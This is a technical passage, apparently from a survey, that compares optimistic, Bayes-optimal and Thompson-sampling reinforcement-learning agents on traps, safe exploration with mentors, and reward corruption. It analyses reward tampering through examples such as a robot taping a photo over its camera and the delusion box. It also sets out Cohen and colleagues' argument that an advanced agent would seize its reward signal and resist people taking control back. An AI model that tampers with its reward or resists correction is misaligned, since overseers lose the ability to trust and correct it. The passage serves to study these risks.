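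The Bayes-optimal agent's safety depends on its prior, and it too would enter the trap if that prior gave the false hypothesis a weight of 0.6. Optimistic AIXI enters if any one of its priors gives the false hypothesis a weight above 0.5. An optimistic agent that ignores hypotheses whose posterior weight is below a cutoff stays out if the cutoff is above about 0.001.

### How discounting hides a permanent loss

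The optimist went seven steps without reward because of a false promise about button $b$, but in the trap it loses all future reward. The next table compares the discounted loss for three kinds of mistake, each of which reduces reward by 0.5 per step. The discounted sums omit the factor $1-\gamma$ to make them easier to compare with undiscounted losses.

| Discount factor | Seven-step test | 29-step plan | Permanent loss |
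|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 3.5 | 14.3 | 500 |
| no discounting | 3.5 | 14.5 | no limit |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the trap's discounted loss of reward is less than twice that of the seven-step test and barely more than that of a useless 29-step plan, because the first 29 steps hold 95 per cent of the total weight. Without discounting, the agent loses 3.5 in reward to the test and 500,000 to the trap over a million steps.

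Discounting can also lead an agent into a trap even when it knows the environment perfectly. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 on each of the next seven steps and 0 forever after. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is worth $1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.52$, slightly more than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the optimal policy takes it. Leike and colleagues note more generally that even the policy with the best discounted value can have linear regret if the environment doesn't allow recovery.

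### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that all agents with a sufficiently broad guarantee face the same danger as Thompson sampling. The guarantee must cover every environment with computable probabilities. Their theorem has one assumption, called No Heaven, which concerns the true environment $\mu$. With probability 1, the agent's value must not come arbitrarily close to the maximum again and again:

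$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V_\mu^\pi(h_t) < 1 .$$

The agent may still get the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly a whole effective horizon at a time.

The theorem applies to any event, meaning any set of possible lifetime histories. An event is accessible infinitely often if there are a computable policy, a kind of situation that a program can recognise, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ that meet two conditions:

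1. The situation occurs infinitely often.
2. Following the policy for $k$ steps from that situation would bring about the event with a probability above $\varepsilon$.

If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues state a slightly weaker version for weakly optimal agents, in which the event may remain accessible from situations that take up a share of the agent's time that shrinks to zero.

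The title refers to the agent's destruction. The theorem covers every event, so it needs no particular definition of destruction. If destruction becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. They admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot that could no longer do so would have lost a great many other abilities too.

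The proof first shows that the agent has to try every action infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. If the agent eventually stops taking some action in such a situation, there is a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent takes that action there again, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal in it too. But the agent never takes the action again, so it experiences the same things in both environments, and its value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. Taking the action would achieve a value of 1 each time the situation recurs, so the gap doesn't go to zero, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument extends to longer plans one step at a time.

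As long as destruction remains accessible, the agent therefore also tries infinitely often the policy that could destroy it. Each attempt destroys the agent with a probability above $\varepsilon$, so its chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound falls below 1 per cent after 459 attempts.

The second environment in the proof is an overpromising hypothesis, which predicts endless maximum reward for trying once more something that has never worked before. An agent that wants to be optimal in every computable environment can't permanently dismiss any such promise, so it has to keep testing them, and in a dangerous world one of the tests will be fatal. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might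 be missing out on a great deal.

A Bayes-optimal agent can avoid this fate because it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with $\gamma = 0.9$ in which one action gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives a reward of 1 from some unknown step onwards or never gives any. Under their prior, a trial at the first step is worth at least 0.5875. After a failed trial at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is 1 in 103, and another trial is worth less than 0.46. The first section treated such stopping as a defect of AIXI, but Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable in a world with traps.

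### Which optimists the theorem covers

Cohen and colleagues apply their result to Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. They call Thompson sampling weakly optimal, although Leike and colleagues proved only that it is optimal in mean and left weak optimality open. The difference doesn't matter for the trap above, because Thompson sampling eventually draws any hypothesis that keeps its posterior weight.

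The theorem doesn't cover Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agents, whose guarantees hold only for smaller classes or under extra conditions. An optimistic agent with a finite list of deterministic hypotheses stops exploring once none of them predicts more reward than it is getting. It enters the trap at once if the list includes the hypothesis that falsely predicts high reward there, but never enters if the untried action isn't optimal under any hypothesis on the list. Optimistic AIXI can also stop exploring, because no finite set of universal priors makes it optimal in every computable environment.

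The optimist with a growing list is closer to Thompson sampling. In the deterministic case with $\gamma = 0$, it eventually admits every hypothesis, including the one that predicts a reward of 1 for the untried action. A low place on the list only delays that hypothesis, and the optimist enters the trap as soon as its predicted reward is the highest.

An optimist with a fixed list is therefore in the most danger early on, when it has the most untested promises. Thompson sampling and an optimist with a growing list are safer at first, but they never become permanently safe.

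### Environments that allow recovery

Leike and colleagues obtain a bound on regret by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. An environment is recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi \left|\, \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*}\!\left[V_\mu^*(h_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\!\left[V_\mu^*(h_t)\right] \right| \to 0 .$$

The first term is the value available to an agent that has followed the optimal policy from the beginning. The second is the value available to an agent that has followed some other policy $\pi$ and only now switches to the optimal one. The difference has to vanish even for the worst $\pi$. In the trap example, it stays at 0.5 because an agent in the trap gains nothing from switching.

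In a recoverable environment, any policy that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret, provided that the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean in every countable class that contains the true environment, so under these conditions it has sublinear regret whenever that environment is recoverable. The theorem gives no rate at which the average loss shrinks.

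Recoverability is a very strong condition under geometric discounting. Suppose a mistake can always leave the agent five steps away from a lever that gives a reward of 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent's best attainable value is then $0.9^5\times 0.5 \approx 0.30$, about 0.20 less than at the lever. This loss is the same at step one million as at step ten, so the environment isn't recoverable. Leike and colleagues mention the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ as an alternative, under which the horizon grows roughly as $\sqrt t$. The same five steps then reduce the value by about 0.012 at step 10,000 and 0.001 at step one million.

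The theorem also applies to optimists that are optimal in mean. These include the optimist with a finite deterministic list, because its gap is zero after some finite time, and optimistic AIXI whenever its optimism condition holds. The optimist with a likelihood cutoff is not guaranteed to be optimal in mean, because it may drop the true hypothesis. If the probability of this is at most 0.01, its expected average regret could stay as high as 0.01 per step.

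In infinite classes, a plain optimist can have linear regret even when every mistake is recoverable. The two-button example is recoverable because button $a$ still pays 0.5 however often the agent has pressed $b$, but the plain optimist presses $b$ forever and loses 0.5 per step. Thompson sampling has sublinear regret there, and so does the optimist with a growing list, which loses at most about $3.5\sqrt t$ by step $t$. For noisy environments in a countable class, there seems to be no theorem that gives an optimist the guarantee Leike and colleagues proved for Thompson sampling.

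### Letting a pessimist choose first

Sunehag and Hutter suggest a two-stage agent for environments with traps. A pessimistic stage first rules out every action that would lead to disaster under at least one hypothesis in the class, and an optimistic stage then chooses among the rest. The error bounds still hold for the remaining actions, but the pessimistic stage may have ruled out the best one.

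In the example with the trap, this agent always takes the safe action. It would do the same even if the untried action really gave a reward of 1 and the trap had a probability of one in a million. It would then miss out on 0.5 reward per step because of a false threat.

In heaven and hell, each action leads to disaster under one of the hypotheses, so the pessimist rules out both actions. The agent then has to reconsider them and still has no basis for choosing. The same happens in the class of all computable environments, where every action leads to disaster under some hypothesis that fits the history. Sunehag and Hutter accept that no agent can guarantee a good outcome in general, and ask instead that agents learn well and choose rationally.

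### Asking a mentor

The pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, by Cohen and Hutter, ignores the least probable threats. It ranks hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a share $\beta$ of the total. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across the hypotheses it has kept.

$\beta$ determines which threats the agent considers. Suppose that the trap is real, but the hypothesis that predicts it has a weight of only 0.03, while the hypothesis with the false promise has 0.97. At $\beta = 0.95$, the agent keeps only the hypothesis with the false promise and enters the trap. At $\beta = 0.98$, it keeps both hypotheses, values the untried action at 0 and takes the safe action.

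To keep such an agent from missing every new opportunity, the designer gives it a mentor, who may be a human. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and computes what the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. Suppose that at $\beta = 0.98$ the agent believes the mentor would take the untried action. When it draws the false promise, it expects the mentor to earn 1, while its own worst-case value is 0.5. If the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, it then lets the mentor act with probability 1/4. A mentor who knows about the trap will take the safe action, and the agent will learn from this how the mentor behaves.

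The agent also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0. In heaven and hell with equal weights, both actions have a worst-case value of 0, so the mentor decides. This works out well if the mentor knows which action leads to heaven.

In the limit, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. With a suitable class of models and a high enough $\beta$, the agent will also very likely never cause a given type of event that hasn't happened before. The designers don't need to know in advance which event to fear, but the mentor may still cause it. However, the agent is too demanding to compute, and it is only guaranteed to do at least as well as its mentor, who might be far from optimal.

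Cohen and colleagues pair a mentor with an ordinary Bayesian agent, which they call Mentee. Mentee defers to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from the result, and otherwise maximises expected reward. They tested it on a grid of 100 cells, each with a 0.2 probability of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of its steps.

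The comparison favours Mentee, since only Mentee had access to a mentor who knew where the traps were. It also doesn't include an optimistic agent. The theorem for Mentee guarantees only that its exploration is as safe as the mentor. Mentee can still enter a trap while maximising expected reward if its beliefs about an untried action are wrong.

### Delegating to an adviser

The agent in Kosoy's work uses a form of Thompson sampling and can delegate single actions to an adviser. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have a probability above some $\varepsilon$ of choosing an action that is optimal in the long run. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. The agent draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy under that hypothesis, but delegates if any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take the policy's next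 action.

This lets the agent refute a false promise without testing it. Suppose that the trap and the false promise start with equal weights, and that the agent drops hypotheses whose weight falls below 0.1. If the promise were true, the untried action would be the best one, and the adviser would take it with a probability of 0.1. Because the action is actually a trap, the adviser never takes it. When the agent draws the false promise, it delegates, and the adviser takes the safe action. Each safe choice multiplies the odds of the false promise by 0.9, so the agent drops it after 21 delegations. If the promise were true, the adviser would take the untried action after about ten delegations on average, and the agent would discover the reward.

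Kosoy proves that total discounted regret grows at most in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$, and the number of delegations at most in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If $1-\gamma$ falls from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$, the effective horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, but the bounds on regret and delegations grow only by factors of 1,000 and 10. Unlike in asymptotic optimality, regret here is measured against the best policy from the beginning, so the full loss from falling into a trap would count.

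The proof covers only finite sets of Markov decision processes with finitely many states. The designer must also set the agent's parameters for a particular discount factor. Most importantly, the adviser must avoid every trap, although it need not recognise them. Cohen and colleagues also want a mentor who can be trusted not to cause a disaster. They would prefer to let the mentor block risky actions if the mentor could recognise them as they arise. But they think that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complex and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger.

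### Hypotheses that stop predicting

A trap can also end the interaction altogether. Some hypotheses in AIXI's class allow for this because their probabilities add up to less than 1. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the condition for such a "semimeasure". A history $x$ must have at least as much probability as all its one-step continuations together:

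$$\nu(x) \ge \sum_a \nu(xa).$$

The missing probability is commonly interpreted as the chance of death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it is equally natural to treat it as total ignorance about what comes next. They study expected utilities based on Choquet integrals, which extend averages to imprecise probabilities. AIXI's usual value function is a special case.

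Suppose a hypothesis gives the untried action a 0.7 probability of yielding the maximum reward of 1 forever and makes no prediction for the remaining 0.3. An agent that interprets the gap as death, with a value of 0, values the action at 0.7. A cautious agent that interprets the gap as ignorance assigns the missing 0.3 to the worst possible future and also gets 0.7. An optimist could assign it to the best possible future and get 1, but it would then value the action at 1 even if the hypothesis predicted nothing at all.

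## A promise kept by taking control of the reward

The overpromising hypotheses in the earlier sections all failed once the agent had acted on them for long enough. But an agent can make a promise of reward come true. Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a camera that checks whether the floor is clean. One of its hypotheses predicts a reward of 1 at every step if the robot tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. The robot does this and receives the predicted reward.

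A policy that earns 1 at every step exists in the true environment, so this hypothesis isn't overpromising in the sense of the first section. It predicts the reward signal correctly, even though the floor stays dirty, and nothing ever refutes it. An optimist with a finite list of hypotheses receives whatever an unrefuted hypothesis promises, so the robot is optimal in the theorems' sense.

If cleaning earns 0.8 per step, an honest robot that never covers the lens always stays 0.2 below the best attainable value, so it meets none of the three standards of asymptotic optimality. Any agent that is asymptotically optimal in a class containing this environment has to end up tampering, as long as tampering remains possible. This applies to Thompson sampling as much as to optimism.

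### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this problem for agents modelled on AIXI. They add a "delusion box" to the environment, which lets the agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program that the box applies to whatever the rest of the environment sends. The box initially passes everything on unchanged, but since the reward is part of the observation, the agent can program the box to output a reward of 1 every time.

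Let $P$ be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, since no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For $\bar r = 0.8$, this threshold is about 0.83. A real agent would probably start earlier, because the calculation assumes that the agent gets nothing if it tries to use a box that doesn't exist, and the maximum reward if it doesn't try.

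Ring and Orseau present this as an informal argument and assume that the agent has already explored enough to be confident about the box. But how much an agent explores depends on its decision rule. An optimistic agent doesn't need that confidence, because one plausible hypothesis in which the box works is enough to make it try the box.

They argue that agents that try to reach a goal or predict their observations correctly would also use the box. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, which has no reason to keep using the box because it can't learn anything about the rest of the environment from outputs it programmed itself.

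In a second version, the environment can also change the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box then gets the maximum reward for as long as its original code keeps running. Ring and Orseau show that, in a simple case, this agent has the same best policy as an agent whose only aim is to survive.

### True reward and observed reward

To measure what the designer loses, we need to separate the signal from what it stands for. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, do this for environments with a finite number of visible states. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, which the designer cares about, and a corruption function $C_s$, which turns it into the observed reward:

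$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

The agent observes only $\hat R$, but its regret is calculated from the true reward. The reward can be corrupted without deliberate tampering. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, though it lost every race. In another, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

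If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can be sure of doing well. Suppose that the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 for baking cakes. In one environment, the true rewards are 0 for the shower and 0.8 for baking. In another, they are 1 and 0.2. The robot observes the same rewards in both, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a fraction $f$ of its time in the shower, it loses $0.8f$ per step in the first environment and $0.8(1-f)$ in the second. One of these losses is always at least 0.4, half of the worst possible loss. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that when the class contains all reward and corruption functions, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

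They then limit corruption to a few states, rule out traps and assume that many states have high true reward. Even so, a Bayesian agent can do almost as badly as possible, whether it maximises observed reward or its best estimate of true reward. After it has seen every signal, it settles on one state, but that state is the worst one in another environment with the same signals. With 25 states open to corruption, the average regret in such a class of environments can reach 0.96 per step.

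Optimism about true reward fails in the same way. If the hypothesis "the shower reward is real" is false, it promises too much true reward, yet the agent can follow it forever because true reward is never observed. In the deterministic case, an excess promise soon led to a wrong prediction because the agent did observe the reward in question.

### Choosing at random among good states

Everitt and colleagues propose a remedy called quantilisation, an idea of Jessica Taylor's. The agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least $\delta$, and stays there. If at most $q$ of the $|\mathcal S|$ states are corrupt, and the other assumptions above hold, a suitable $\delta$ keeps the average regret to at most

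$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}\right)^2 .$$

With one corrupt state in a thousand, this is about 0.06. The method works because a random choice among many good states will probably miss the corrupt one, whereas a maximiser goes to it if its signal is the highest.

They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. They compared the quantilising agent with two versions of Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience. One version acted at random 10 per cent of the time. The other, called "softmax", chose actions with probabilities that increased with their estimated values. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

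| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning's observed reward averaged about 0.92 in all three settings, but almost none of it was real, because the agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent did much better with two or four goal tiles, although its results varied widely between runs, depending on which tile it settled on.

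If the agent chose evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile, its average true reward would be 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72 with one, two and four goal tiles respectively. The results are close to this for two and four goal tiles. With one goal tile and $\delta = 0.8$, however, the agent earned only 0.049, so it apparently ended up on the corrupt tile in most runs.

The experiment didn't include an optimistic agent or a Thompson sampling agent, but both would probably settle on the corrupt tile too. Once a Thompson sampling agent has learned the signals, the tile with the highest signal is the best choice under every hypothesis it can still draw. A quantilising agent keeps choosing at random even after it has learned all the signals.

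Another remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues prove that, without traps, an agent can learn all true rewards if it can check each state from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states when at most $q$ are corrupt. If two are corrupt, five reports are enough because at least three are correct. A Bayesian agent that maximises true reward then has sublinear regret.

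### Testing where the reward comes from

In the cases so far, the agent comes across a corrupt state while exploring. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent would look for a way to control its reward. The podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* (Hear This Idea) explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

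Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The "distal" hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the "proximal" hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can tell them apart by holding paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward will then match the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. From then on, the agent has no reason to improve the world except as a way of controlling what the camera sees.

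The argument makes six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, the agent can probably manage it, given a rich enough choice of actions.
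6. It can beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the test, and the last two are needed to conclude that people could not stop what follows. In an article reprinted by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival, because an agent that controlled its signal would still have an incentive to prevent anyone from taking that control away. In the interview, Cohen says that such an agent would keep adding safeguards even if they reduced the risk of losing its reward only from one in a million to one in ten million.

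The assumptions don't hold for every agent. Cohen thinks the third fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the computer simulating the game. He has also designed an agent that violates the second.

Under the proximal hypothesis, holding up a piece of paper with a 1 on it brings the maximum reward immediately, while under the distal hypothesis the agent first has to improve the world. Once the proximal hypothesis is on its list, an optimist holds up the paper because it expects the reward, so the argument doesn't need to assume that it values information. However, an optimist may have less reason to protect its reward afterwards. As long as one plausible hypothesis predicts that the reward will continue without safeguards, adding them can't raise the highest reward the optimist can expect.

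One objection is that training with reward need not produce an agent that pursues reward. A person may expect a drug to feel wonderful and still refuse it, and a trained program might keep pursuing whatever other goals it has acquired. Cohen answers that some tasks require an agent to work out what brings reward as it goes along. His example is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each, and has to find out quickly what counts as success. This answer is fairly convincing for such tasks, but less so for a program that does one familiar task. The objection doesn't affect the three agents compared here, because they maximise the reward signal by definition.

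The interviewer also objects that an agent could more easily change its own code or memory than take over the world. Cohen replies that this wouldn't secure its reward for long, since people would notice and shut it down.

Some people suggest marking some rewards as wrong during training, for instance by pressing a button whenever paper covers the lens. But that evidence also fits a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, that the reward equals what the camera records unless someone presses the button. Cohen leaves open whether many such signals could make the proximal hypothesis complicated enough for the agent to ignore it.

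### Honest work or tampering

We compare the three decision rules on one choice. Honest work gives a reward of 0.8 at every step. The agent assigns probability 0.05 to the hypothesis that tampering gives a reward of 1 at every step, and otherwise expects tampering to give 0. The agent can go back to work after a failed attempt. We again use $\gamma = 0.9$ and 29-step plans for Thompson sampling.

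To a Bayes-optimal agent that gives success the probability $p$, an attempt is worth

$$p + (1-p)\times 0.9\times 0.8 = 0.72 + 0.28\,p .$$

This exceeds 0.8 only when $p$ is above $2/7$, or about 0.29. At $p = 0.05$, the three agents therefore behave as they did with the two levers in the first section, where the doubtful lever had the same probability of giving reward.

| Agent | First attempt | Reward lost if tampering fails | True reward to the designer if it succeeds |
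|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | never | 0 | 0.8 per step forever |
| Optimist | first step | 0.8 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | after 551 steps on average | 23.2 | 441 on average, then 0 |

The last two columns don't discount later rewards. The last also assumes that only honest work has any true reward.

Optimism affects how soon the agent first tampers, but not what it does once tampering has worked. The first reward of 1 rules out the hypothesis that tampering yields no reward, and no other action can yield more than 1, so the optimist and Thompson sampling keep tampering forever. The Bayes-optimal agent would do the same if it ever tampered by accident.

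If tampering works, the optimist does best on observed reward, and the Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.2 per step. The ranking of the agents is reversed if we count true reward instead.

When $\gamma$ is above about 0.987, the Bayes-optimal agent is patient enough that it too tampers at the first step. But if a failed attempt leads to a permanent shutdown with a reward of 0, tampering becomes a gamble like the trap in the previous section. The Bayes-optimal agent then tampers only when $p$ is above 0.8. A pessimistic agent that considers failure possible keeps working, while the optimist still tampers at once.

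Even an optimist finds tampering less attractive when it takes longer to prepare. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 forever after two unrewarded steps is worth 0.81, just more than honest work, but after three it is worth only 0.73, so the optimist keeps working. The longest preparation it accepts rises from two steps to 22 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 223 at $\gamma = 0.999$. Such short-sightedness, or "myopia", is one of the safeguards that Cohen and colleagues discuss, but it also rules out honest projects that take equally long to produce reward.

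## Optimism and Thompson sampling compared in experiments

Besides the theorems and small calculations above, researchers have compared optimistic and posterior-sampling agents by running them on the same problems, mostly between 2011 and 2019. Many of these experiments used bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards, like the levers in our examples. Others used small Markov decision processes. The experiments measure how much reward an agent loses under ordinary uncertainty. They hardly ever include a false hypothesis on purpose, and they don't count how often one takes control of the agent's choices.

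Optimism was the standard method at first. According to *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013), almost all algorithms with good bounds on learning time relied on it. In the same year, *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) showed that bounds for certain optimistic algorithms carry over to Thompson sampling. In simulations, however, Thompson sampling often did much better than these optimistic algorithms.

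### Many favourable errors at once

Osband and Van Roy (2016) offer an explanation in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*. Their main optimistic algorithm, UCRL2, keeps a separate range of plausible values for every state and action, and plans as if each had its most favourable value. Each range may be reasonable, but a model that combines all the most favourable values can be far too optimistic. Their sampling algorithm, PSRL, draws one complete model before each episode and follows that model's best policy until the episode ends.

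Suppose an agent chooses in each episode between staying at home for a reward of 0.6 and opening a door that leads at random to one of 100 rooms. Every room gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. After 25 visits to each room, the standard error of a room's average reward is 0.1, so the usual 95 per cent range runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. An optimistic agent values every room at about 0.7 and therefore opens the door. But its estimate of the average over all rooms uses 2,500 results and has a standard error of only 0.01, so 0.7 is 20 standard errors above the true average of 0.5.

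The optimist keeps opening the door until the range for a typical room no longer reaches 0.6. This takes about 96 visits per room, or 9,600 episodes, during which it loses 960 in reward. An optimist with a single range for the average would need about 96 episodes and lose 9.6. Separate ranges overstate the uncertainty tenfold here, and by a factor of about $\sqrt{S}$ with $S$ states. PSRL's random errors mostly cancel out across the rooms, so after 2,500 episodes it would practically never draw a model whose average exceeds 0.6.

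The model with every room at 0.7 promises too much reward, though nobody introduced it deliberately. Sunehag and Hutter's optimist judges each hypothesis as a whole, so it may detect the error sooner. If its class contained only this model and the truth, a likelihood cutoff of 0.01 would remove the false model after about 53 episodes. The cutoff protects less well if the class contains every combination of room values, because the optimist can then choose a hypothesis that raises the values of only the rooms where it happened to be lucky.

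Osband and Van Roy ran a similar problem for 1,000 episodes, with fixed rewards of 0 or 1 in the rooms. As the number of rooms grew, UCRL2's estimates became far too high, even when it was given the exact probability of each room, while PSRL's stayed stable. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) repeats the explanation but attributes the overestimates to the shape of UCRL2's range for transition probabilities. That can't be the reason when those probabilities are given, and the separate ranges for rewards are enough to cause the overestimates. Longer episodes have a similar effect, because the agent is optimistic again at every step.

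A better optimistic algorithm would need ranges that account for all the states and steps together. Osband and Van Roy expect that someone could define such an algorithm, but they suspect that finding its best policy would take too much computation. The corresponding search in a related bandit problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.

The experiments also included a variant of PSRL that draws several models and gives each action the highest value that any of them predicts. It performed almost the same as PSRL but needed more computation. This suggests that the loose ranges do more harm than optimism itself. However, the variant is optimistic only about the models it draws. With ten draws, a false hypothesis of weight 0.001 has about a 1 per cent chance of being drawn, whereas a plain optimistic agent always considers it.

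### A long chain

Osband and Van Roy's main test uses a chain of $N$ states with two actions, left and right. Each episode starts at the left end and lasts $N$ steps. Only the policy that goes right at every step earns anything on average, so an agent that explores inefficiently needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to learn it.

The experiments compared UCRL2, PSRL and a variant called Gaussian PSRL, which adds random noise to its value estimates instead of sampling a complete model. The algorithms ran on chains of 2 to 100 states, with ten random seeds and up to ten million episodes each. Learning time was the number of episodes until the average loss per episode fell to 0.1.

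The table shows how total regret and learning time should grow in theory, ignoring logarithmic factors. $H$ is the length of an episode, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the total number of steps.

| Algorithm | Growth of regret | Learning time on the chain | Effect of a chain ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ | $N^5$ | 100,000 times as many episodes |
| Gaussian PSRL | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | $N^4$ | 10,000 times |
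| PSRL | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ (conjectured) | $N^3$ | 1,000 times |

The measured learning times grew at almost exactly these rates. PSRL was many orders of magnitude faster than UCRL2, and both sampling agents learned the best policy in every run. The close match is a little surprising, because the bounds for sampling agents apply on average over problems drawn from their prior, and a chain this difficult is not typical of that prior.

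Osband and Van Roy claim to prove only the weaker bound $H\sqrt{SAT}$ for PSRL. An older result by Bartlett and Tewari would have implied that no algorithm could guarantee less regret in the worst case, but Osband and Van Roy report that its proof is incorrect. The strongest lower bound with a correct proof is of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$, so the conjecture could still be true.

Their own proof also has a doubtful step. It must bound how much better the future can look in a sampled model than in the average one. The future value may depend on the sampled transition probabilities, so they replace it with the worst possible value function, but then apply a result that holds only for a value function fixed in advance. Suppose an action has led exactly once to each of 10,000 states, the agent started with a uniform prior, and values lie between 0 and 1. The worst possible error is then about 0.27,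 but their bound at 95 per cent confidence is only about 0.05. The general case needs another argument, though the step is sound if no state can recur within an episode, because the future value then doesn't depend on the sampled transition.

Designers often make optimistic algorithms less cautious by narrowing their ranges. Osband and Van Roy tried this too, multiplying the ranges by factors as small as 0.01. This sometimes sped up learning, but learning time still grew just as steeply with the length of the chain. With the narrowest ranges, some runs never found a good policy, perhaps because the ranges no longer contained the truth.

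PSRL was also robust to its prior. On a chain of ten states, it learned well when the settings of the prior varied over several orders of magnitude, and had problems only when it changed its beliefs about reward too quickly. But all these priors were vague and spread their weight smoothly over many models, so the result doesn't show how PSRL would cope if a large share of the weight were on a specific hypothesis that promises too much reward.

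### Results that arrive late

Random draws have another advantage when an agent has to wait for the results of its actions. Chapelle and Li (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, simulated a bandit in which results came back in batches. Thompson sampling lost less reward than an optimistic algorithm that always took the action with the highest upper confidence bound, and its relative advantage grew as the batches got longer.

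The two levers from the first section show why. Here "plain" is true, so the right lever never gives a reward, and "rich" has a weight of 0.05. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5. With a delay of $d$, the agent learns the result of a pull just before it acts $d$ steps later, so a delay of 1 is the usual case. The table shows the average number of times each agent pulls the right lever in its lifetime.

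| Delay | Optimist | Thompson sampling, new draw at every step | Thompson sampling, 29-step plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 29 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.5 | 29 |
| 100 | 100 | 6 | 33 |

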